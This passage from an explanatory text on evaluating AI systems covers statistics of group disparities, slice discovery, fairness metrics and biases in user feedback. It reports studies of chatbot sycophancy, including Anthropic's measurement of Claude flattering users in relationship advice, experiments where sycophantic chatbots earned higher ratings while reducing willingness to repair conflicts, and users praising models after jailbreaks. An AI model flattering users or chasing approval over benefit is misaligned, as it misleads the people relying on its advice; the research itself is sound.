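Under a common rule of thumb, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The ratio of 0.58 fails this test. But if the shop counts the claims that the model lets through, the rates are 94.7% and 91%, so the ratio is 0.96 and the same model passes. A toolkit can't determine which ratio matters. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets no such target for general-purpose systems, because their developers can't foresee all the uses. It recommends that developers disclose how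 a system was built and test it under different designs and inputs, so that people who know the setting can judge what is fair there.

The results in the table are also less certain than they look. The Polish recall of 60% comes from only ten frauds, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. Recent versions of Fairlearn can estimate such intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, but the team has to request them.

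### Twenty small groups

The measured difference between the best and worst groups grows with the number of groups, even if the system treats everyone alike. Suppose a team tests 20 groups of 50 people, and the true error rate is 10% in every group. By the standard error formula used for overall metrics, chance alone typically moves a group's measured rate by 4.2 percentage points. The best group will typically have a measured error rate of about 3% and the worst about 19%, and the difference between them will be about 16 points on average.

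A manager who saw those two figures would probably order an investigation of the worst group, although there would be no real problem to find. Even with 500 people in each group, the best and worst groups would differ by about five points on average.

Confidence intervals help show the uncertainty in each group's error rate, but the usual formula works badly for small groups. If a group has no errors in 50 cases, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying certainty that the system never fails. The Wilson interval, which works better with small samples and extreme rates, runs from 0% to 7.1%. For a group with nine errors in 50 cases (18%), it runs from about 10% to 31%.

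Even good intervals cause false alarms when a team looks at many of them. A group needs ten errors for its Wilson interval to lie wholly above 10%. Any one group has a 2.5% chance of reaching ten errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 groups does is 39%.

The Bonferroni correction, which Eloundou and colleagues used in the name study, lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25% for 20 groups, so a group needs 13 errors before the team treats its error rate as higher than 10%. This prevents nearly all the false alarms but makes the team miss more real problems. If one group's true error rate were 20%, twice that of the others, the team would detect it only 19% of the time, compared with 56% without the correction.

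A team that only wants a list of groups to investigate can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged groups rather than the chance of any false alarm. This is suitable because an investigation that finds nothing takes only some staff time. A published accusation of discrimination needs stronger evidence.

Another approach is to let the groups share information. A multilevel model, also known as a mixed-effects model, pulls each group's rate towards the overall rate, and it pulls small groups hardest because their own data are least reliable. In a simple version:

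- adjusted rate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate)
- w = variance of true rates between groups / (that variance + the group's sampling variance)

Suppose the groups' true error rates typically differ from the 10% average by three points. For a group of 50, w is one third, so a measured rate of 18% becomes 12.7%. For a group of 500, w is 0.83, and the same 18% becomes 16.7%. The model estimates the true variation from how much more the measured rates vary than they would by chance. If they vary no more than that, w is close to zero and every group's estimate is about 10%.

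The adjusted rates are more accurate on average, but they can understate how badly a small group fares. A group of 50 with a true error rate of 20% would get an adjusted rate of about 13% on average. A team should therefore publish the measured rate and the group's size next to the adjusted rate.

The same models can handle intersecting groups, such as older Polish speakers. They estimate an effect for age, an effect for language, and an extra adjustment for each combination. Gender Shades illustrates why the adjustment is necessary. IBM's error rate was 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and 12% for darker-skinned men. Adding the increases for gender and skin tone to the 0.3% baseline would predict 18.8% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.7%. Barocas and colleagues consider these models well suited to intersecting groups, but caution that they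 often rely on strong assumptions about the data.

### Letting software look for the groups

All these calculations depend on someone choosing the right groups, such as users of the old app in the earlier example. Automated slice discovery searches for slices that nobody thought to compare, usually in four steps:

1. The software represents each case, either by recorded properties such as language and device or by an embedding like those Clio uses.
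2. It searches for sets of similar cases with unusually high error rates.
3. It describes each set in words, so that people can understand what the cases have in common.
4. The team tests the description on new data.

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues presented in 2019, works on recorded properties. It begins with slices defined by one property, such as Polish messages, and adds conditions where necessary, for example narrowing the slice to Polish messages from the old app. It looks for large slices where the model's errors are worse than elsewhere by a substantial and statistically significant margin. Its descriptions are exact because they are the search conditions, but it can't find a pattern that no column records, such as sarcasm.

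The number of possible slices grows quickly as more properties are combined. With ten properties that each have five values, there are 50 slices defined by one property, 1,125 defined by two and 15,000 defined by three. At the usual 5% threshold, about 800 of these would look significant by chance even if there were no real differences. Slice Finder therefore limits false discoveries as it searches.

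Domino, developed by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues in 2022, can find patterns that aren't recorded in any column of the dataset. It uses embeddings from a model trained on both images and text to group cases with similar content and similar errors, then describes each group with the phrase whose embedding matches it best. In tests on 1,235 groups with known problems, Domino correctly identified 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

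Newer methods have language models write the descriptions. EvalTree, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to identify the skill each test question requires. It groups similar skills into a tree, from broad abilities to narrow ones, and a language model names each branch. It then looks for branches where the tested model scores poorly. EvalTree can describe much subtler patterns than Slice Finder can, such as a particular kind of reasoning, but its groups depend on the language model's judgement of what each question requires.

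In the name study, GPT-4o also described differences between groups of replies. It found, for example, that stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female protagonists, a pattern nobody had to specify in advance. This isn't obviously a fault, since some users might welcome it, so people still have to judge which differences matter.

The fourth step matters more when the description is fluent, because a language model can write a plausible description of even a random collection of cases. A team should turn the description into a rule, apply it to conversations that were not used in the search, and measure the error rate again.

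Suppose a search of the shop's conversations finds 60 about kettles received as gifts, and the chatbot failed in 45% of them, compared with 18% overall. The next week, the team picks out 70 new conversations of the same kind and finds that the chatbot failed in 21, or 30%. Some decline was likely, because the search had selected the group for its high failure rate. But the new confidence interval, from about 20% to 42%, lies above 18%, so the shop has good evidence that the chatbot serves these customers worse.

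## What a difference between groups does and does not show

A team that finds a gap between groups too large to be chance still has to find out what caused the gap. Anthropic faced this problem when it studied how its Claude models respond to people who ask for personal advice.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used Anthropic's Clio tool on a million random conversations from March and April 2026, keeping one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier picked out about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

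An automated grader then looked for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. For example, Claude might agree that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Why Anthropic chose relationships

Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, but Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of all conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic, so they contributed 3 percentage points to the overall rate of 9%. Spirituality would have had to make up about 8% of conversations to contribute as much.

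The other 88% of conversations contributed the remaining six percentage points, a rate of about 7%. If Anthropic brought relationship conversations down to that rate, the overall figure would fall from 9% to 7%.

Choosing by volume makes sense if each sycophantic reply does about the same harm. A team more worried about severe harm might choose differently. Anthropic found that people asked about medication doses, infant care and immigration, and it plans separate tests for such high-stakes subjects.

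The relationship figure is based on about 4,500 conversations, so its standard error is only about 0.6 points. Mistakes by the grader are a greater concern, because they may be more common in some subjects than in others. Comforting someone after a break-up probably looks more like sycophancy than explaining a pension does. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of the grader's decisions by hand, using conversations users had allowed them to read.

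### Does pushback explain the gap?

Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Claude may be sycophantic in relationship conversations because people push back more in them.

A rough calculation from Anthropic's rounded figures, which is not a result the company reported, suggests that the frequency of pushback explains very little. If pushback had the same effect in every subject, the expected sycophancy rates would be:

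- relationships: 21% × 18% + 79% × 9% = 10.9%
- other subjects: 15% × 18% + 85% × 9% = 10.4%

The difference is about half a point, while the actual gap is about 18 points (25% against 7%). The other published figures imply an overall rate of just over 10% instead of the published 9%, but this discrepancy is far too small to change the conclusion.

Pushback is almost certainly not the only reason Claude is more sycophantic in relationship conversations, even if it has a stronger effect there. If it were the only reason, relationship conversations without pushback would have the ordinary 9% rate, and Claude would have to be sycophantic in about 85% of those with pushback. Because the rate for all conversations with pushback is only 18%, the rate for other subjects with pushback would then be about 5%, which would mean that pushback makes Claude less sycophantic on those subjects. Anthropic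 suggests that Claude finds it harder to stay neutral under pressure when it has heard only one side of a story, and one-sided stories may also mislead it when nobody pushes back.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between 18% and 9% is due to pushback. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail this if somebody challenges it. But a user whom Claude flatters from the start has little reason to object, and such conversations raise the rate in the group without pushback. To measure the effect directly, researchers could take the same conversations, add or remove the user's objection, and compare Claude's next replies.

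Anthropic used the patterns it had found to write artificial relationship conversations for training. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

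These results come from a stress test, so they don't show that sycophancy halved in ordinary use. The researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. The improvement therefore doesn't confirm the explanation based on pushback.

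### When groups ask for different things

The kettle shop's chatbot succeeded in 85% of English conversations and 61% of Polish ones. Suppose the shop had just sent its Polish customers a recall notice with a link to the chatbot, so that most of them were asking for refunds. The results might look like this:

| Request | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 6,750 of 7,500 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
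| Refund requests | 688 of 1,250 (55%) | 667 of 1,150 (58%) |
| All requests | 7,438 of 8,750 (85%) | 762 of 1,250 (61%) |

The Polish success rate is higher for both kinds of request but 24 points lower overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. It happens here because the chatbot succeeds less often on refund requests, which make up 92% of the Polish conversations but only 14% of the English ones.

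The shop can divide the gap into two parts:

- Different requests: if English customers had sent the Polish mix of requests, their success rate would have been 8% × 90% + 92% × 55% = 57.8%. This is 27 points below their actual 85%.
- Different results for the same kind of request: the actual Polish rate is 61%, about three points above 57.8%.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same division to explain why a model's performance changes over time. One part comes from a change in the inputs, and the other from a change in outcomes for the same inputs. The method looks for groups in which either part is large. An expert has to choose beforehand the smallest group and the smallest change worth considering.

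Dividing the data further can mislead the analyst. Suppose the chatbot misreads Polish order questions as refund requests, and the log records them that way. The recorded request type is then partly a result of the fault, and a comparison within each type would hide it. The table would look the same if those customers really had asked for refunds, so the shop has to find out how the labels were produced.

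A breakdown can also reveal harm that overall results don't show. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be fairer in one respect made it less fair in others. The overall results showed no such effect, but separating them by context showed that, in ambiguous contexts, the model had become significantly less fair regarding physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

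Simpson's paradox can affect even randomised experiments if the share of users who receive each version changes. Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) warn in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* that gradual releases at Microsoft made it easy to choose the wrong winner. For example, suppose the shop gives a new chatbot to 1% of customers in a normal week and 50% in the week of a recall. In the first week, the new version succeeds in 86% of conversations and the old version in 85%. In the second, the rates are 71% and 70%. The new version is better in both weeks, but its combined rate is 71%, against 80% for the old version, because nearly all its conversations took place in the difficult week. The shop can avoid the mistake by comparing the versions within each week.

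### Why the best possible predictor can do worse for one group

Even a very good model trained on plenty of data will not necessarily perform equally well for everyone. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers an ideal predictor that gives each person's true probability of an outcome, given the information available. Even this predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of the situations the paper analyses.

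Imagine a hospital that predicts which patients will return within a month. Some patients have a 10% risk and the others 50%, and the predictor knows exactly which are which. It predicts that the low-risk patients won't return, and is right 90% of the time. For the high-risk patients it is right half the time, whichever answer it gives. If 80% of younger patients and 20% of older patients are low-risk, its accuracy is:

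- younger patients: 80% × 90% + 20% × 50% = 82%
- older patients: 20% × 90% + 80% × 50% = 58%

The predictor treats people with equal risks alike, and nobody could make it more accurate with the same information. The 24-point gap exists because older patients' outcomes are harder to predict.

If the hospital flags everyone with a 50% risk for extra care, other common metrics differ too:

| Metric | Younger | Older |
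|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 58% |
| Returning patients who were flagged | 56% | 95% |
| Other patients flagged unnecessarily | 12% | 69% |
| Flagged patients who returned | 50% | 50% |

The second row suggests that the system neglects younger patients, and the third suggests that it burdens older ones with unnecessary care. The last row shows no difference.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) studied software that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across groups found by an automated search. Some of this variation may have been because the condition was more common in some groups. But sensitivity, the share of real cases detected, also varied, from 10% to 98%, and the paper concludes that prevalence alone can't explain the differences. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the software was at fault. In the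 hospital example, sensitivity differs by 39 points even with a perfect predictor, because the groups contain different mixtures of easy and hard cases.

Equal performance can also mislead. If a faulty model were right 58% of the time in both age groups, the breakdown would show no gap, even though predictions for younger patients would be 24 points less accurate than the hospital could provide.

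In this argument, "best" means best with the available information. If the hospital had better records for older patients, it might be able to tell which of those at 50% risk would return. So even a gap that no model could close with the existing data may result from the hospital's decisions about what to record.

### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the ordinary breakdown. The analyst gives more weight to some people in the whole population until their mix matches the group's, then compares the two results:

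difference = group's result − weighted result for everyone

In the hospital, the weighted accuracy for a population with 20% low-risk patients is 58%, the same as for older patients, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

Real patients differ in many ways at once, so analysts usually train a second model to estimate from each person's characteristics how likely they are to belong to the group. People who resemble the group's members get more weight. Which group is reweighted affects how reliable the result is. If the kettle shop adjusted its Polish conversations to match the English mix, the 100 Polish order questions would have to represent 86% of the traffic. Each would count almost 11 times, so a few lucky answers could greatly change the result.

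A weighted comparison is a form of conditional independence test, which asks whether group membership still matters once something else is held fixed. Two of these tests are especially useful:

- Same inputs: do people with the same recorded characteristics have the same outcomes, whatever their group? If not, group membership carries information that the other inputs miss.
- Same score: do people to whom the model gives the same score have the same outcomes? If not, a 50% risk score means something different for each group.

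In symbols, these conditions are Y ⊥ A | X and Y ⊥ A | R, where Y is the outcome, A is the group, X is the inputs and R is the score. The hospital's predictor satisfies both.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on California census data, with one model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and another that predicted whether they had public health insurance. For income, people's recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. For insurance, they generally did not, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group. A developer would have more reason to look for information missing from the insurance model.

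Adjusting for more factors can widen a gap as well as narrow it. In the March edition of its *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about three points. When the researchers also adjusted for the model, type of use and country, it rose to four.

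The best figure depends on the question. If people learn with experience to choose a better model, adjusting for the model removes part of the benefit of experience. None of the adjustments can account for people who tried Claude, got poor results and left. Anthropic acknowledges that the gap could come from this survivorship bias, or from differences between early and late adopters, rather than from learning.

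LinkedIn uses the same-score test when its AI distributes scarce opportunities, such as places in a recruiter's search results. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) explains that equally qualified candidates should get similar scores whatever their group. If the test shows a gap, the company's procedure is to look for the cause before changing anything, then try remedies that don't use demographic data, such as better training data, and use demographic data only as a last resort.

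An earlier LinkedIn paper, *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), explains why comparing groups' average outcomes isn't enough to tell whether they were held to the same standard. Suppose a company hires everyone with at least a 50% chance of doing well. If one group contains many outstanding candidates, its recruits will do better on average, even though the company applied the same standard to everyone. The paper instead compares the results of the least qualified candidates selected from each group, which show where the standard was set.

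Bad models can pass these tests. Suppose the hospital gave all older patients their group's average risk, 42%, while still scoring younger patients individually. The older patients' scores would be accurate on average, since 42% of them did return. But if only patients with a score of at least 50% got extra care, no older patient would get any. The same-score test would not reveal the problem, because no younger patient has a score of 42%. A weighted comparison can also miss a poor model that makes the same mistakes for similar people in every group.

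### When the records are selective or wrong

All these comparisons become less reliable if some people are missing from the data. The hospital might not know about patients who return to a different hospital, for example. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several cases, assuming that the model is the best possible one for each group in the available data:

- If people's presence in the data depends only on their recorded characteristics or their group, the model still estimates risks correctly for everyone.
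- If it depends only on the outcome, the risks are wrong, but people with the same score still have the same true risk in every group.
- If it depends on the outcome together with the group or other characteristics, the same score can mean different true risks in different groups.

The last case is the most dangerous because the available data may contain no sign of the problem. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the outcome. Of the people with the outcome, they kept 50% in one group and 25% in the other. Suppose the hospital's records had the same gaps, with older patients' returns more likely to be missing. Among patients with a true risk of 50%, the recorded rate of return would be 38% for younger patients and 24% for older ones.

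A model that learned these rates would match the records perfectly and pass the same-score test, but it would underestimate older patients' risk the most. A correct model that gave both groups a score of 50% would fail the test. Collecting more records in the same way would not help. The hospital would have to find out what happened to the missing patients or state an assumption about them.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that software trained on X-rays wrongly classified patients as healthy more often in groups that have historically received worse care.

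Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) reply in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not establish the cause. In one dataset, 7–9% of X-rays from women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 14–21% for younger women. A single cut-off score would probably produce different error rates for groups that differ this much.

Their more serious objection is that doctors may have missed illnesses in the patients whose records served as the answer key. Suppose doctors had recorded 20 of 100 sick patients in one group as healthy. A perfect model would detect illness in all 100, but the test would count 20 of those answers as mistakes, so the model would appear to treat that group worse. A model that had learned to copy the doctors would unfairly miss those 20 patients, yet it would get a perfect score and show no gap between groups.

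### What an unexplained gap justifies

Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge the possible reply that a patient whom the software wrongly sends home suffers the same harm whatever caused the error. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis* that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of the criticisms but maintained that the biases must be addressed before hospitals use such software.

This reply is a convincing argument for caution. A hospital can postpone using a program without knowing why it fails some patients more often. But engineers need to know why before they can fix it, because better labels, a different cut-off and more varied training data solve different problems. If the labels are wrong, they first have to find out whether the program is failing those patients at all. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which presents software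 for finding such gaps in medical models, advises readers to treat them as signs of different performance, not proof of unfairness.

A gap can matter even after a team has explained it. If the kettle shop's Polish customers do badly because they mostly want refunds, translating more help pages won't help them much. But 39% of them still leave without what they came for, and improving the refund process would help them most.

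A team can also set a minimum standard for every group. LinkedIn does this where its AI isn't distributing scarce opportunities, such as when it recommends jobs to members. The company separates equal treatment by its AI from the fairness of the whole product. If only 20% of the qualified candidates for a job are women, a search that returns 80 men and 20 women can pass LinkedIn's test of equal treatment. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that equal treatment may preserve existing inequalities, so LinkedIn also considers changes to the product, such as suggesting that recruiters widen their search.

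Sometimes the right decision is to stop using a system. Amsterdam developed a model to detect welfare fraud and revised it after tests showed bias. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, when the city tried the revised model on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and it abandoned the model.

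## What user feedback measures

When users run into a failure that no metric covers, some of them complain. But feedback comes only from people who react, and it covers only what they notice. The main forms differ in what a team receives and what it can do with it:

| Form | What the team receives | How it sorts this | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or stars | One mark, usually on one reply | Counts marks by version, language or date | Why the user clicked, and what everyone else thought |
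| Menu of reasons | One or more listed reasons | Counts each reason | Reasons not on the list, and which component failed |
| Written report | The user's own words, sometimes with the conversation | Groups similar reports and ranks them by severity | How common the problem is |
| Interview | A person's account of using the product | Labels passages by theme | What the person forgot or never noticed |
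| Observed session | Actions and remarks during use | Labels events by theme | What people do when nobody is watching |
| Implicit feedback | The next message, an edit, or a departure | Classifies it with rules or a model | The user's reason |

### How many people rate replies

Very few users rate the replies they get. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a programming assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 replies, or 0.6%, and those ratings came from 2% of conversations. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give thumbs ratings.

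It is harder to establish how users who leave ratings differ from those who don't, because the second group provides no ratings to compare. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback. They cite a product in which 34% of the feedback was positive although the true quality was 83%, but both figures come from an earlier publication of their own correction method.

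*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79.8% of 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude from October 2024 to November 2025 had a thumbs-up. Dissatisfied users could still be over-represented among those who gave ratings. If 95% of all users were satisfied, for example, a thumbs-up share of 80% would mean that dissatisfied users were nearly five times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. Sharma and colleagues suspect that people mostly rate conversations that went notably well or badly, but they did not test this.

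### How response bias changes a score

Response bias is the distortion that arises because people who give feedback differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot sends one million replies, 90% of which satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 3% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer receives:

- 900,000 × 1% = 9,000 positive ratings
- 100,000 × 3% = 3,000 negative ratings

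The score is 75%, which is 15 points too low. If a redesign makes the thumbs-down button harder to find and only 2% of dissatisfied users click it, the developer receives 2,000 negative ratings and the score rises to 82%, even though the replies are no better than before.

Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this. With 12,000 ratings, the 95% confidence interval around 75% extends less than one percentage point either way, so a rise to 82% would look like certain progress. But the interval reflects only chance variation among the people who rate.

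The underlying relationship is:

positive / negative ratings = (satisfied / dissatisfied users) × (click rate of satisfied / click rate of dissatisfied users)

In the first case this is 9 × 1/3 = 3, or three positive ratings for each negative one. The developer knows the 3 but neither of the numbers that produced it. Each of these situations would yield the same 9,000 positive and 3,000 negative ratings:

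| Replies that satisfy | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 75% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Morandi and Viswanathan studied the problem in a simulation. They took a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored replies, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated users who rated some topics and experiences more readily than others. The plain share of positive ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped the conversations by topic were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. When the researchers also gave the models rough information about how readily users respond, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

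A team's own feedback records would be identical in all three situations in the table, which suggests that the team cannot get this knowledge from them, although Morandi and Viswanathan believe it can. The team needs outside evidence, such as a direct question to randomly chosen users. With 400 answers, it could estimate a satisfaction rate of 90% to within about three points, provided that nearly everyone it asked replied.

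Trends in ratings are hard to interpret because the mix of rated interactions can change. The share of positive ratings for Claude rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025. The models may have improved, but raters' uses of Claude also changed, with software development making up a shrinking share of rated interactions. An A/B test removes differences between the users of two versions, but one version may still make people more willing to leave a rating.

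### Reasons, reports and interviews

Practitioners complain that a thumbs-down doesn't identify the fault, so some add a menu of reasons. Suppose a kettle shop's chatbot offers "wrong", "unhelpful" and "too slow". A Polish customer who receives an English help page could reasonably choose "wrong" or "unhelpful". Another customer may choose "wrong" because the chatbot invented a policy. Both complaints can therefore end up under "wrong", although the first fault is in the search component and the second is in the model's reply.

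A written report can describe a problem that isn't on a menu of preset options. It can't show how often the problem occurs, because ten complaints about a wrong refund might represent ten cases or a thousand. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports help people discover harms, but that someone has to combine them before developers can act. That person has to work out whether differently worded complaints describe the same fault, and whether five angry messages came from one customer.

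In an interview, a researcher can ask what the user was trying to do and expected to happen, but few people take part. If a problem affects 10% of users, 11 interviews have a 69% chance of including at least one affected user. If it affects 1%, the chance is about 10%.

Watching people use the product can reveal faults they would never report, such as the in-car assistant's bug that delighted a user. But people may try harder or be more polite about the product when a researcher is present. Nam and colleagues preferred logs partly because Google's servers collected them automatically, which avoids many of the biases of laboratory studies.

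### What people do next

Those logs contained far more implicit feedback than ratings. Nam and colleagues had a Gemini model judge whether each message after the first was positive, negative or neutral about the previous reply. Pasted error messages often looked like complaints, so a second step separated them from the words the developer had typed.

The model labelled about 8% of messages as expressing a feeling, with about 7% negative and 1% positive. That 8% is more than 13 times the share of replies with ratings. The labels matched human judgements in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. Developers who had expressed more negative feelings were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks, with a correlation of 0.15.

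A third of the conversations contained a single message, so they gave no signal of this kind. In these logs, a developer who got the right answer and left looks the same as one who gave up. Even a clear complaint shows only how the user saw the reply. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer she doesn't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

Edits have a similar ambiguity. A user may rewrite a sentence because it is false or because it doesn't sound like her.

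Chang and colleagues looked for signals that don't require the user to write or click anything. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid participants and tracked their eyes through webcams as they read chatbot replies. When models had only the text of two replies, they correctly predicted which one a participant preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the mouse movements raised this to 64%. The movements were most informative for long replies, which people have to scroll through. But some participants read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the reply, so a long pause may mean interest in one person and confusion in another.

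### Feedback inside ordinary conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what users write after an unsatisfactory reply. They used WildChat and a second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, in which many people were testing and comparing models. Besides praise, they distinguished four kinds of negative feedback:

- rephrasing the request;
- pointing out that the reply is wrong;
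- pointing this out and explaining how to correct it;
- asking for something the reply left out.

The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in the LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 in the WildChat conversations. From the fifth message on, nearly every message contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

These rates are far higher than Google's 8%, largely because the definition is broader. Under it, a polite request to label a chart's y-axis counts as negative feedback, although it expresses no annoyance. The LMSYS figures are also unrepresentative because the conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback.

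Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback so that they could analyse more conversations. In complete conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. Their larger analyses are subject to the same errors.

User praise was a poor guide to the quality of replies. Some users praised the model and encouraged it to continue after a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to do something its rules forbid. In the LMSYS data, the requests that led to praise were of lower average quality than randomly chosen ones. Training a model to produce more of the replies that users praised would reward some replies that break its rules.

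Complaints often explain what a reply was missing, but training on them gave mixed results in one study. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once using only the original request. They then trained two small models on each set of rewritten replies. Using the complaints raised the score in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions. It lowered the score in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder tasks from real users, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they suggest is that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

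### Is the feedback poor, or the grading?

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such results underestimate feedback because automated graders miss the improvements it produces. They took 1,000 real replies that users had complained about. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, each revised the replies with and without seeing the complaint, and a grader judged whether each revision addressed the complaint.

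The same grading model then compared pairs of revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column below covers only the cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not:

| Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Grader preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

An ideal grader would score 100% in the last column. The grader could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily prefer the faulty answer in the other cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models are worse at judging corrections to mistakes they could not have fixed on their own. They also found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often than substance, and that the grader seemed to favour stylistic changes.

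The figures from real conversations are weaker evidence than they look. When people checked 63 of the decisions about whether a problem was fixed, Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All three columns depend on these decisions. The test also favours revisions made with feedback, because a model that has read a complaint will naturally address it, even if the complaint was wrong.

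A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers inserted errors into 2,000 replies to mathematical, programming and similar questions, so each reply had something definite to fix. Kappa was 0.81. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%. When only the revision made with feedback was right, the grader preferred it in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. Graders therefore miss some corrections, though perhaps less often than the results from real conversations suggest.

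The researchers also varied how much the feedback revealed. The small model's success rates were:

- 49% with no feedback;
- 60% when told only that something was wrong;
- 66% when told what was wrong;
- 81% when told how to fix it.

Even a thumbs-down with no explanation could therefore help a model revise its answer. However, the feedback in this experiment was always correct, and real users sometimes make mistakes.

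Not every valid complaint calls for a change to the product. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may not want a vegan one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to select the real complaints that should affect the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and it selected 47.9% of them. They tested only those complaints, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter, which may explain part of the disagreement.

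The two papers also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that feedback helps a model repair the reply the user commented on, but they didn't train a model on feedback. Their results give developers a reason to distrust graders that dismiss user feedback, but don't show that training on feedback would make the next model better for everyone.

### Why approval and benefit diverge

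People usually rate a reply before they know its consequences. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids, the customer may click thumbs-up long before the shop refuses to pay. People also often can't check whether a reply is true, and they may rate it highly because it tells them they are right.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested the effect of this kind of agreement. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Only the participants rated the replies, not the other people in the conflicts. Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example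 by apologising.

Many people choose flattery even after trying alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

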